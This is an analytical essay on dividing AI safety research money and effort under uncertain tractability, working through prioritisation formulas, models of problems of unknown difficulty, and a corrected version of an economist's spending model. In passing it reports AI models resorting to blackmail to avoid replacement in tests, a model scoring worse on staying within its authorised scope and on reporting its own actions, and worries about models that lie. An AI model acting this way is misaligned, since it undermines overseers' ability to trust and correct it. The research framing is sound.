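# Allocating AI safety research effort under uncertainty about tractability

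## What has to be divided, and how priorities are compared

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, either because people misuse a system or because the system acts against its developers' wishes. Money and trained researchers are limited, so somebody has to decide how much each kind of research gets. Every field has this problem, but AI safety is unusual because nobody knows how hard its central task is. Experienced researchers' guesses range from nearly done to perhaps impossible.

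### The resources, and who controls them

Money and researchers' careers are both scarce. Foundations and governments give grants, and AI companies pay their own safety staff, but each researcher decides what to work on. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative work when he thought current methods would be enough.

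AI companies hold most of the computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its own to a new team for aligning superintelligent systems. People and machines can partly substitute for each other, and there is a rough estimate of the trade-off. In an informal poll mentioned in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), alignment managers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said they would have given up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools.

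Political attention is harder to measure, but campaigners and researchers compete for it. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) argued on the forum LessWrong over whether people worried about AI should spend their money and effort on aligning it or on slowing it down. Both already get a substantial share.

### The kinds of work

*Alignment* is the attempt to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. *Evaluation* means testing what a model can do and how it behaves, and includes red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to see how it fails. *Interpretability* researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings.

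*Security* has a wide meaning here. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes protecting a model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to run it), using AI to defend other software, and containing AI agents that may be malicious. Containment overlaps with *control*, which means limiting the damage a system can do even if its aims are wrong. *Governance* covers laws, technical standards and companies' own rules about when to hold a model back. Research on the *ethics of present systems* deals with harms that AI already does to people, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

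Across 6,442 AI safety and ethics papers from 2020 to 2025, more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other, according to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). So a funder who shifts money from one field to the other should probably not expect researchers to switch fields as well.

Conference papers give a picture of how research effort is currently divided. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while ethics stayed between 5 and 7%. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 35% were on interpretability, 19% on red-teaming and 18% on training models to be aligned. Control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk together accounted for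 28 papers, or 1.3%.

Papers are a poor measure of effort. The safety field grew up largely outside universities, and much of its work never appears at conferences, so the count of 28 papers probably understates how much work is done on those subjects. Silva also acknowledges using a narrow definition of safety. Even with generous allowance for both problems, the split is very lopsided. It resulted from thousands of separate decisions about what to fund, work on and publish, rather than from an overall plan.

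### Why nobody knows how hard it is

Researchers worry most about systems that are more capable than their overseers in all areas, and those do not exist yet. Evidence about how hard safety problems are therefore comes from weaker systems and may not apply to stronger ones.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) gives two reasons why alignment might become harder. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. Today a person can read a record of what a model did, see whether it misbehaved, fix the fault and try again. That process will stop working once a model's work is too complex for anyone to follow, because no one will be able to say for certain which outputs were bad. The misbehaving models found so far have also been easy to catch, because they tend to write their bad intentions into their visible reasoning. Hubinger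 expects to encounter models that are better at lying, which would be harder to catch.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, is more optimistic about the same facts. Simple fixes worked very well in 2025. Anthropic's developers made some extra training data against "agentic misalignment", such as a model resorting to blackmail to avoid replacement, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards the rate in their tests fell to essentially zero. Yet Leike also calls this alignment "on easy mode", since people could still understand what the models were doing. The team also spent a good part of 2025 on supervising models at hard, fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test for a right answer, and made almost no progress. Leike offers a best guess as to why, but says they don't really know. If a well-equipped team can't explain why its own research failed, a funder is unlikely to predict which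 research will fail next.

Success on one model does not guarantee success on its successor either. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done. The tests caught the problem, which can be read as good news about them, but the result is a reason not to assume that the improvements of 2025 will continue in a straight line.

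So opinions vary widely. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. By October the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell was taking the much gloomier view stated in the title of The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

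A funder, however, needs to know how much more research would reduce the risk of disaster, rather than how high the risk is. More research is a waste of money if the risk is 5% and nothing anybody does will change it, but a bargain if the risk is 50% and effort readily reduces it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, comes closer to what a funder needs with a claim about tractability. In a line that Transformer quotes, he writes that risk seems "very elastic to how much people try".

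### Good done per extra dollar

The usual method for comparing problems splits the value of an extra dollar into three factors. The fullest public account is 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from a charity that advises people on careers. (It calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability".)

*Importance* is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem, so dividing it up gives the good done for each per cent solved. *Tractability* is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in resources would solve. *Neglectedness* is how few resources the problem already gets, and so how large a proportional increase one more dollar is. Multiply them:

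(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

"% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar, which is what the funder wants to know. The equation is true by definition and contains no information about the world until somebody fills in the numbers. Splitting good done per extra dollar into factors is useful because people find the factors easier to estimate than the whole.

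Take two problems of equal importance:

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Resources now, per year | $100M | $5M |
| Share solved by 1% more resources | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Increase in resources from an extra $1M | 1% | 20% |
| Share solved by the extra $1M | about 0.1% | about 0.4% |

B is one-fifth as tractable as A but twenty times as neglected, so the extra million does four times as much good there. (A 20% increase is large enough for diminishing returns to matter. If each doubling of resources brings the same progress, the figure for B is nearer 0.37%, but B is still the better choice.) People who would fund A because B is too hard are considering tractability but ignoring neglectedness.

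The table is about *marginal value*, the good done by the next dollar, which can be very different from the average over all the dollars already spent. 80,000 Hours gives the example of childhood immunisation. It is one of the most effective things anyone has done for global health, so governments and large foundations already pay for it, and a new donor is less likely to do the most good there. Because people take the best opportunities first, a research programme with an excellent record may likewise gain little from one more researcher.

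*Opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative use of the same money or time. A donor who gives the million to A solves 0.1% of A, which looks like a result, but gives up solving 0.4% of B. The same applies to a researcher's year or a block of computing time. Opportunity cost is easy to miss because a project that was never done has no results to publish.

### Where the numbers come from

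The importance of a problem depends on values as well as facts. Silva points out that most companies' rules for dangerous models have triggers for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for racial discrimination, and argues that whether a harm is called "catastrophe" or "bias" depends on who is harmed, not how severe the harm is. Many people in AI safety would answer that extinction is worse than any of the other harms, and measuring tractability more carefully would not settle that disagreement.

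Neglect is a good sign only if other people have bad reasons for it. B may get just $5M because funders have overlooked it, or because everyone who looked closely decided that nothing would work. Ageing, for example, lies behind almost two thirds of ill health worldwide, but few institutes work on its causes, partly because many scientists think it is very hard to do anything about.

How a problem is defined also affects its score. "Combating malaria" will score better than "global health" because someone has already picked out a promising part of the larger problem. In AI safety, Leike argues that researchers only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. This is a far more tractable goal, if it is enough. Hubinger supports the plan but warns that making such a model trustworthy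 may require solving some of the hard parts of alignment. A funder who multiplies the tractability of the smaller goal by the importance of the larger one will overestimate the value of the work.

Gekker and colleagues applied a similar formula to AI security. Fourteen experts rated the importance of proposed projects, seven others rated the effort required, and researchers counted the existing efforts on each. They calculated cost-effectiveness as importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1)). Lacking better information, they split the credit equally among everyone working on the same thing, and the "+1" counts the new project.

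The rankings by importance and by cost-effectiveness were almost entirely different. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI scored 46.89 for importance, the highest of any project, but 0.18 for cost-effectiveness. A public hub of security guides and training materials scored only 8.75 for importance but 2.29 for cost-effectiveness, nearly thirteen times the strategy's score. I would not rely on the exact scores, because a top mark of 5 was converted to 100 points and a 4 to only 10, so one expert's mark could change a project's score a lot. Some of the paper's authors also disclose that they work for companies that sell services it recommends. But the difference between the two rankings is much too large to be caused by rounding.

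80,000 Hours says tractability is typically the hardest of the three to score, because it requires a forecast while the others mostly require measurement. In *Strategic Cause Selection*, staff at Coefficient Giving, the foundation that first devised the method, write that they now put significantly more weight on importance than they did a decade ago, and somewhat less on tractability. They have found that a cause that looks hopeless in its second year may look quite feasible by its fifth. They cite their early grants to the movement for more housing in American cities, which has since won major changes to the law. One such success shows that a pessimistic score can be wrong, but not how often that happens.

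### Paying to find out

Sometimes it makes sense to put research effort into improving an estimate. *Value of information* is how much we expect a decision to improve if we learn something before making it.

If problem B's tractability is equally likely to be 0.04% or zero, the average is still 0.02%, so B still looks like the better choice, with the million dollars solving an expected 0.4% of it. A study that revealed the true value would let the donor give to B and solve 0.8% of it if tractability is 0.04%, or give to A and solve 0.1% of that problem if B's tractability is zero. The average of these outcomes is 0.45%, a gain of 0.05 of a percentage point. The donor could therefore spend up to about $110,000 of the million on the study and still expect to do better than by giving to B without it.

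Often the way to learn whether a research approach is feasible is to try it. This is one reason 80,000 Hours gives extra credit to problems that nobody has tried to solve.

The example was simple because it had two possible values and known odds. Even so, B stops beating A if B's tractability is overestimated by a factor of four or more. In 80,000 Hours' scoring table, the share of a problem that doubling resources might solve ranges from 0.01% to 100%, a ten-thousandfold range, and there is no row for zero. What should a funder do differently when the tractability figure is a guess spanning several orders of magnitude and the true value may be zero?

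## A model for problems of unknown difficulty

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Global Priorities Project, 2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a model for problems when nobody knows even to the nearest factor of ten how much work they need. The model is meant for one-off problems, such as proving a conjecture or building an economically viable fusion reactor. Giving every child a laptop is hard too, but it is one known task repeated many times, so we can estimate the cost fairly well. A conjecture needs proving only once, and the time it took to prove the last one is a poor guide to how long the next will take.

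### An unknown threshold

In the model, each problem has a threshold, D, that nobody knows in advance. Total effort below D achieves nothing, and total effort of D solves the problem completely.

Cotton-Barratt has a rough test for being this ignorant: no tenfold range of difficulty, from X to 10X, has more than a 30% chance of containing D. Someone who passes the test probably has a broad, smooth hump of probability in mind. The model replaces the hump with a flat box. Between a lower limit x and an upper limit y, every tenfold range is equally likely to contain D, which statisticians call a *log-uniform* distribution. The chance that a total effort of z is enough is then

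log(z ÷ x) ÷ log(y ÷ x)

Suppose that D lies between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years and is equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold steps in that range. Then 1,000 researcher-years have a 25% chance of being enough, and 10,000 have a 50% chance. Each doubling of effort adds the same 7.5 percentage points, a pattern known as *logarithmic returns*. The probability of success rises smoothly, but the problem itself goes from unsolved to solved in a single jump, at a point nobody can predict.

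Now suppose that researchers have put in 1,000 researcher-years and failed. They can rule out every value of D below 1,000, so the three remaining steps share all the probability. The chance that raising the total from z to some larger figure z′ will succeed is

log(z′ ÷ z) ÷ log(y ÷ z)

Doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years gives log 2 ÷ log 1,000, or about 10%. A single extra researcher-year gives 1 ÷ (z × ln(y ÷ z)), where ln is the natural logarithm, or about 1 in 6,900.

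After failure, the next doubling has a 10% chance of success, up from 7.5% at the start. This odd result occurs because the model assumes that a solution exists within the range it covers.

### If the problem may be impossible

The model assumes that the task is possible. When a reader asked how long one should expect to practise a Harry Potter spell before it worked, Cotton-Barratt replied that anyone who doubts a task is possible should use the model only to estimate the chances of success if it is. AI safety problems may not be solvable, so the calculation has to include that possibility.

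Imagine 800 problems like the one above, half of them impossible. The first 1,000 researcher-years on each solve a quarter of the 400 possible ones. That leaves 700 unsolved, of which 300 are possible, so the chance that any one of the unsolved problems is possible has fallen from 50% to 43%. Doubling the effort then solves about 30 of the 700, or 4.3%. The same sum at later stages gives:

| Researcher-years so far, without success | Chance that the problem is possible | Chance that a doubling succeeds, if it is possible | Chance that a doubling succeeds |
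|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 7.5% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 43% | 10% | 4.3% |
| 10,000 | 33% | 15% | 5.0% |
| 100,000 | 20% | 30% | 6.0% |

As failures accumulate, success becomes less likely overall but more likely at the next doubling. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) show the same pattern in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, using a lost letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. After seven drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to a third, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to a third.

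Unlike opening another drawer, each doubling takes twice as much effort as the last. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 researcher-years takes a hundred times as much effort as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so success per researcher-year falls about seventyfold between those two rows of the table. The rising figures in the last column are therefore no reason to continue.

The value of working on a problem falls in proportion to the chance that it is impossible. If there is a 43% chance that the problem is solvable, work on it is worth 43% of what it would be worth if the problem were certainly solvable. The calculation should use the current 43%, not the original 50%. This reduction can change a decision, since a problem that is certainly solvable, equally hard and half as important would now be slightly more valuable to work on.

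It takes much more confidence to make the work nearly worthless. Somebody who began 90% sure that the problem was impossible would still give the doubling a 0.8% chance of success, and somebody who began 99% sure would give it about 0.08%. If success would prevent a global catastrophe, even the smaller chance could justify a lot of spending. A mathematical proof that AI can't be controlled would therefore settle the matter only if it were very convincing and applied to the whole practical problem.

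### From one problem to a whole field

A funder usually supports a field rather than a single problem. Cotton-Barratt argued that a field's actual returns, not only its expected returns, should be logarithmic if three conditions hold: the difficulties of its problems are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, harder problems are not systematically more or less valuable than easy ones, and no single discovery is worth far more than all the rest.

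If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each tenfold increase in total effort brings roughly the same benefit. This is because about as many problems need 10 to 100 units of work as need 100 to 1,000, and both groups bring about the same total benefit, but the harder group takes ten times as much work. The pattern is similar if researchers know everything and always pick the problem with the most benefit per unit of work.

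If researchers don't know how hard each problem is and work on all of them at once, returns fall more slowly. Cotton-Barratt modelled this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. As total effort rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the value of the next unit fell by a factor of 1.4, compared with a factor of 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems it fell by a factor of 1.9, which is close to logarithmic.

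Some evidence supports this pattern. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, points out that the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year stayed roughly level while research spending grew exponentially, as we would expect if returns were logarithmic. Other factors may also have slowed drug approvals. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher noticed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources behind them grow exponentially.

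The logarithmic rule is weakest for young fields such as AI safety. A study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which Cotton-Barratt cites, compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in new ones. Under a square-root rule, doubling the total effort raises total output by 41%, so each doubling adds more than the last. Counting contributors is an indirect way to measure progress, but if progress follows the same pattern, the logarithmic model undervalues extra work in a new field.

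The choice of curve affects actual grants. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) wrote that it tends to treat returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, and cited Cotton-Barratt's model. It used a gentler curve for the charity evaluator GiveWell, where doubling the spending lowers the value of the next dollar by about 23%, compared with 50% under logarithmic returns.

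### How much tractability can vary

The model also turns tractability into something a funder can calculate. In a follow-up, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt assumed that somebody will probably solve the problem eventually, so that an extra dollar mainly brings the solution forward. With annual benefit B, annual spending R, and a probability p of success by the time total effort has grown from z to y, each extra dollar returns about

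(B ÷ R) × p ÷ ln(y ÷ z)

B represents importance, 1 ÷ R represents neglectedness, and the remaining terms represent tractability. For fusion, Cotton-Barratt guessed at a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time the world has done a hundred times as much research. These inputs give about $22 of benefit per dollar. They are guesses, but a funder can see which ones to dispute.

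The upper limit y enters the model through a logarithm, so a bad guess about it has a limited effect on the estimate of tractability. If a problem is certainly solvable, the upper limit would have to be more than 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times the work already done for a doubling of that work to have less than a 1% chance of solving it. Tractability can be very small only if p is low or there is good reason to think that success is still out of reach.

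Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, made this into a rule of thumb. Kwa takes a typical problem to be one that a doubling of resources has a 10% chance of solving. If another problem were ten times less tractable, a thousand times the resources would give only about a 10% chance of solving it. Kwa thinks humanity could do much better than that at very hard things, such as starting a colony on Mars. A problem ten times more tractable than the typical one would be solved by a single doubling, and such problems are rare among those that are important and neglected. So most problems worth considering lie within a hundredfold range of tractability, much narrower than the ten-thousandfold range in 80,000 Hours' scoring table.

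If that is right, people can't easily dismiss a problem that is 300 times as important as another by saying that it is a hundred times harder to make progress on. But Kwa allows three exceptions:

- Returns may be far from logarithmic. Clearing a huge pile of rubbish costs about the same per lorryload from start to finish.
- The problem may be impossible in theory, as teleportation may be.
- There may be no plan of attack, so that nobody knows what to spend the money on.

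AI alignment could fall under either of the last two. One reader quoted a summary of the view at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long worked on alignment: "we don't see a promising angle of attack on the core problem". For anyone who agrees, the hundredfold rule isn't a good argument for more alignment research of the usual kind.

Other readers of Kwa's post found cases where logarithmic returns clearly fail. One pointed out that when COVID appeared, raising spending from $1 million to $2 million had no real chance of getting vaccines to billions of people, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion did. Another had looked into adapting to extreme heat, a very neglected cause, and found no organisations to fund.

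Another mistake is to replace the whole range of possible difficulties with one best guess. In the example, after 1,000 researcher-years of failure, the middle of the remaining range is about 32,000. Suppose that the rest of the world will have done a total of 30,000 researcher-years by the time the solution is needed, and a funder can add 5,000 more. A funder who relied on the best guess would conclude that the extra work will turn failure into success. Under the model, it has a 2.2% chance of doing so, even if the problem is certain to be solvable.

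Relying on the best guess can also make a project look less valuable than it is. If the rest of the world will reach only 10,000, an extra 5,000 looks useless, because 15,000 is far below the best guess of 32,000. Under the model, the extra 5,000 has a 5.9% chance of making the difference between failing and solving the problem, so it is worth more than twice as much as the project that looks decisive.

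### A bad idea or a hard problem

The threshold model adds all effort together, but researchers divide theirs among different approaches. When an approach fails, they have to decide whether the idea was bad or the problem just needs more time. Nicholas Wu, an economist at Microsoft Research, models that decision in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026).

In the model, a solver can think up a new approach at any time, at a fixed cost. Each approach is either sound or flawed, and the solver can't tell which. Work on a flawed approach never succeeds, while work on a sound one succeeds at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easy. The solver doesn't know whether the problem is easy or hard, and wants to succeed early while limiting the total cost of new approaches.

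If the solver knows how hard the problem is, the best plan is to work on one approach for a fixed time, then drop it for good and think up another. If the difficulty is unknown, the best plan includes returning to earlier approaches. In one of Wu's numerical examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being sound, and the problem has a 50% chance of being hard, in which case sound approaches succeed at half the rate. The solver should work on the first approach until time 1.06, work on a second until 2.12, and then split effort between the two until 2.25 before starting a third.

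Wu's formulas show why. By the time the solver drops the first approach, the chance that it is sound has fallen to 41%, and the chance that the problem is hard has risen to 60%. After the second approach also fails, the chance that the problem is hard rises to 69%. The chance that the first approach is sound rises to 43%, even without further work on it, because its failure is now more likely to be due to the problem's difficulty.

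The old approach's expected rate of success still falls, because hard problems take a long time to solve even with sound ideas. But a new approach has lost more of its appeal, and starting it would take extra effort.

So an AI safety funder may have reason to reconsider a research agenda dropped years ago if the agendas that replaced it also fail. However, Wu's solver can resume an old approach with no extra effort, whereas a real team may have dispersed, and new researchers would have to learn the work again. Wu also treats approaches as equally promising at the outset, which is hardly true of alignment research, but argues that the main result still holds when they differ.

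Wu's solver never stops trying new approaches if "hard" means only slow to solve. If "hard" means impossible, the solver stops adding approaches after a maximum number and keeps working on the old ones only because the model puts no penalty on work. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) describes a search that continues until it succeeds, even though its methods may be useless. For example, a researcher who fails to find a parasite in soil has reason to doubt the test, but if the test works, the parasite is now more likely to be in water. The models differ in their details, and I wouldn't want a funder to copy a stopping rule from either.

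Wu then adds a funder, who can see whether the researcher succeeds but not how the researcher divides the work. The researcher does all the work of thinking up new approaches but gets only part of the reward, so tries fewer of them than would be best for the two together. If both know how hard the problem is, the funder should offer a larger share for early success. If they don't, repeated failure makes the researcher pessimistic, and the funder can do better by raising the share later. Few safety grants work like a stake in a start-up, but researchers on grants may well have the same reason to stay too long with the approach they already know.

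### Deadlines, partial progress and the choice of range

The threshold model has no deadline, but safety research has to succeed before dangerous systems arrive. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) adds an uncertain deadline. In this version, the chance that one more unit of work succeeds is inversely proportional to the total work done by the deadline, so an extra year of research counts for more if the deadline is near.

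The paper compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away, using guesses from colleagues. The median guesses were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that safety research for late arrival would get ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these makes work aimed at early arrival about 3.3 times as valuable as work aimed at late arrival. But if research done today attracts more researchers, and the field grows exponentially as a result, work aimed at late arrival is about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at early arrival. The guesses varied a lot, with those for the ratio of total work ranging from 1.4 to 30. Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, and weakly favoured doing more work aimed at early arrival.

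A deadline also weakens a defence of the flat box. People can often see that the next bit of work won't solve a problem, just as an extra $100 won't solve fusion. Cotton-Barratt answers that this matters little, because work done now still brings the eventual solution closer. But if the deadline comes first, there may be no eventual solution. Suppose everyone can see that a problem needs at least 20,000 researcher-years, and the world will manage only 5,000 before the deadline. Doubling the effort from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years then has no chance of solving it, rather than a 10% chance.

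The assumption that partial solutions are worthless has the opposite effect. The simple fixes of 2025 made AI models behave better, although nobody had solved alignment. If safety consists of many such problems, each worth something by itself, the version of the model for whole fields fits better, and a funder can expect some return well before all the problems are solved. But Cotton-Barratt warns that one sub-question may account for almost all of the difficulty, in which case solving the others helps very little. Disagreements about the value of today's safety work are often about whether the difficulty is concentrated in this way.

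The model also treats a thousand people working for one year as equal to a hundred people working for ten. Some research can't be sped up by adding people, because each step depends on the result of the one before. If only 300 people can usefully work on a problem at once, going from 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years takes 30 years however much money there is. A late surge of funding would then produce less progress than the formula predicts, which is a reason to start slow theoretical work early.

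Finally, the model's user has to choose the range. Raising the upper limit in the example from 1 million researcher-years to 100 million cuts the chance that a doubling succeeds from 4.3% to 2.7%. Lowering it to 10,000 raises the chance to 10%. These changes are modest given how much the limits differ. The original guess about impossibility matters more. Raising it from 50% to 90% cuts the chance from 4.3% to 0.8%, and the model provides no basis for choosing between those two guesses.

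The amount of work already done also matters a great deal, because it is mostly outside the logarithm. If only 100 of the 1,000 researcher-years were relevant, one more researcher-year is about 7.5 times as likely to solve a problem that is certainly possible as it would be if all 1,000 were relevant. Unlike the problem's difficulty, the amount of relevant work is something a funder can check.

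## An economist's estimate of how much to spend when spending may not work

The threshold model helps a funder compare problems, but it doesn't determine how big the whole budget should be. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones assumes that AI is coming and estimates what share of national income the United States should spend on making it less likely to kill everyone.

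When American agencies set safety rules, they typically value preventing one expected death at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). During the Covid pandemic, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. These comparisons suggest a large budget, but they don't account for whether the money would reduce the risk.

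### The model

Jones puts that into a risk function:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here x is what each person spends, N is the number of people, and δ(x) is the chance of extinction from a one-time risk that arrives after T years. With no spending, the chance is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of this risk, and α sets how quickly it does so. To make α easier to judge, Jones defines ξ as the share of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would remove, so that αN = −T × ln(1 − ξ).

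In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. Spending one year's GDP then reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP reduces it to 0.625%. No amount of spending can reduce it below 0.5%.

People divide their income y between consumption c and safety spending x. They choose x to maximise u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV, where u is the satisfaction they get from consumption, V is the value of the rest of their lives, and β discounts the future. The best choice meets the first-order condition

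u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

On the left is the satisfaction lost by consuming one dollar less, and on the right is the value of the extra safety that the dollar buys. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the condition becomes

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ(x) × (βV ÷ u′(c)c)

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last term is the value of remaining life divided by consumption. An American life at $10 million is worth about 180 times annual consumption of $56,000. With a 1% risk and a guess of 0.01 for η, the right side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so about 1.8% of GDP should go to safety.

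The full calculation gives much larger figures, because at the best level of spending η is usually far above 0.01:

| Case | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Extinction risk left |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
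| People also value one future generation | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from 0 to 2%, φ from 0 to 1, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million and T from 5 to 20 years. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%.

Jones presented the same results in August 2025. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones keeps the main conclusion that spending at least 1% a year can be justified in most scenarios. An article by Gilson (2026) from Stanford's business school again reports an average of slightly more than 8%, with zero in about a third of the runs.

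### A mismatch in the units

The baseline result can't be right, because the supposedly optimal plan costs more than two and a half times the most it could gain. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP, but by Jones's own estimate, eliminating all the removable risk would be worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP.

The cause seems to be a mix-up of units. Jones measures spending as a share of ten years' income but measures the value of life in single years of consumption. Allowing for age and discounting, that value is about 120 years of consumption, which is only 12 ten-year blocks. Jones's formula uses 120. To fix this, multiply the cost side of the first-order condition by T:

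T × u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

At baseline, the best level of spending then falls from 15.8% of GDP to zero. The back-of-the-envelope figure also falls, to 1.8% of one year's GDP in total, or 0.18% a year over ten years.

With a ten-year horizon, the correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. So 15.8% is the right answer for someone who puts the risk at 10%, and 8.3% for someone who puts it at 5%. The median AI researcher in the survey Jones cites gave 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Anyone who trusts those estimates and the other baseline guesses still has a case for a huge budget, but a 1% risk is not enough to justify one.

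### When to spend nothing

Spending nothing is best if even the first dollar costs more than it gains. At x = 0 the slope of the risk function is −αNφδ₀, so Jones's condition for spending nothing is

αN × φδ₀ × βV ÷ u′(y) < 1

For small ξ, the best budget is zero when roughly ξ × T × WTP < 1, where WTP (willingness to pay) is the value of removing all the removable risk, in years of GDP. Jones's baseline values give 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If any one of φ, ξ or the risk were one-fifth as large, the result would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero.

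With the units corrected, T drops out and the condition becomes −ln(1 − ξ) × WTP < 1. The baseline figure is then 0.42, which means the first dollar buys 42 cents' worth of safety. The next table gives the lowest extinction risk at which any spending pays, with the other baseline values unchanged:

| Share of the risk that money can remove | Share of that removed by a year's GDP | Lowest risk, Jones's formula | Lowest risk, corrected |
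|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 50% | 0.59% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 20% | 0.73% | 7.3% |
| 20% | 20% | 1.8% | 18% |
| 10% | 10% | 7.8% | 78% |

The effects of the two kinds of low tractability multiply. Someone who thinks that most of the risk cannot be removed, and that progress on the rest is slow, needs a very high estimate of the risk before spending anything is optimal in the model. For Jones's simulated ranges, the correction raises the share of cases in which spending nothing is best from a third to more than four-fifths.

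### Choosing before the facts are known

In each simulation, Jones draws a set of values and finds the best level of spending for someone who knows them. A real government has to pick one budget without knowing the values, and the average of the best levels across simulations can be the wrong choice.

Suppose that safety research either works or is useless, with equal odds. If it works, the first $100 billion spent brings benefits worth $180 billion, the second brings $120 billion, and the third brings $80 billion. A planner who knew that it worked would spend $200 billion, and one who knew that it was useless would spend nothing. The best budget for a planner who doesn't know is zero, not the $100 billion average of those two budgets, because the even odds halve the expected benefits and even the first $100 billion then brings only $90 billion.

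Now suppose that the three steps of research, if it works, bring $400 billion, $250 billion and $80 billion. The planner who knows it works would still spend $200 billion and the one who knows it doesn't would still spend nothing, so the average is still $100 billion. The uninformed planner expects $200 billion from the first step and $125 billion from the second, and should spend the full $200 billion. The average is therefore too low here, but it was too high in the previous example.

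The same problem arises in climate economics, where Crost and Traeger (2013), in *Optimal climate policy*, point out that averaging such runs treats all the uncertainty as resolved before the first decision.

Under the original formula, a planner who must choose one spending level for all of Jones's ranges should spend a little under 11% of GDP, compared with the 8.1% average over the simulations. With corrected units, the first dollar brings an expected 49 cents of benefit, so the planner should spend nothing, even though the average over the simulations is still above zero. If the risk could be anywhere up to 10%, a range Jones also tried, the same planner should spend about 4% of GDP a year.

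A government can also change its budget as it learns. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, notes that information about the danger arrives while AI is being adopted, whereas the planner in Jones's model decides only once. Early spending could therefore provide useful information as well as directly affect the risk.

### What the money would buy

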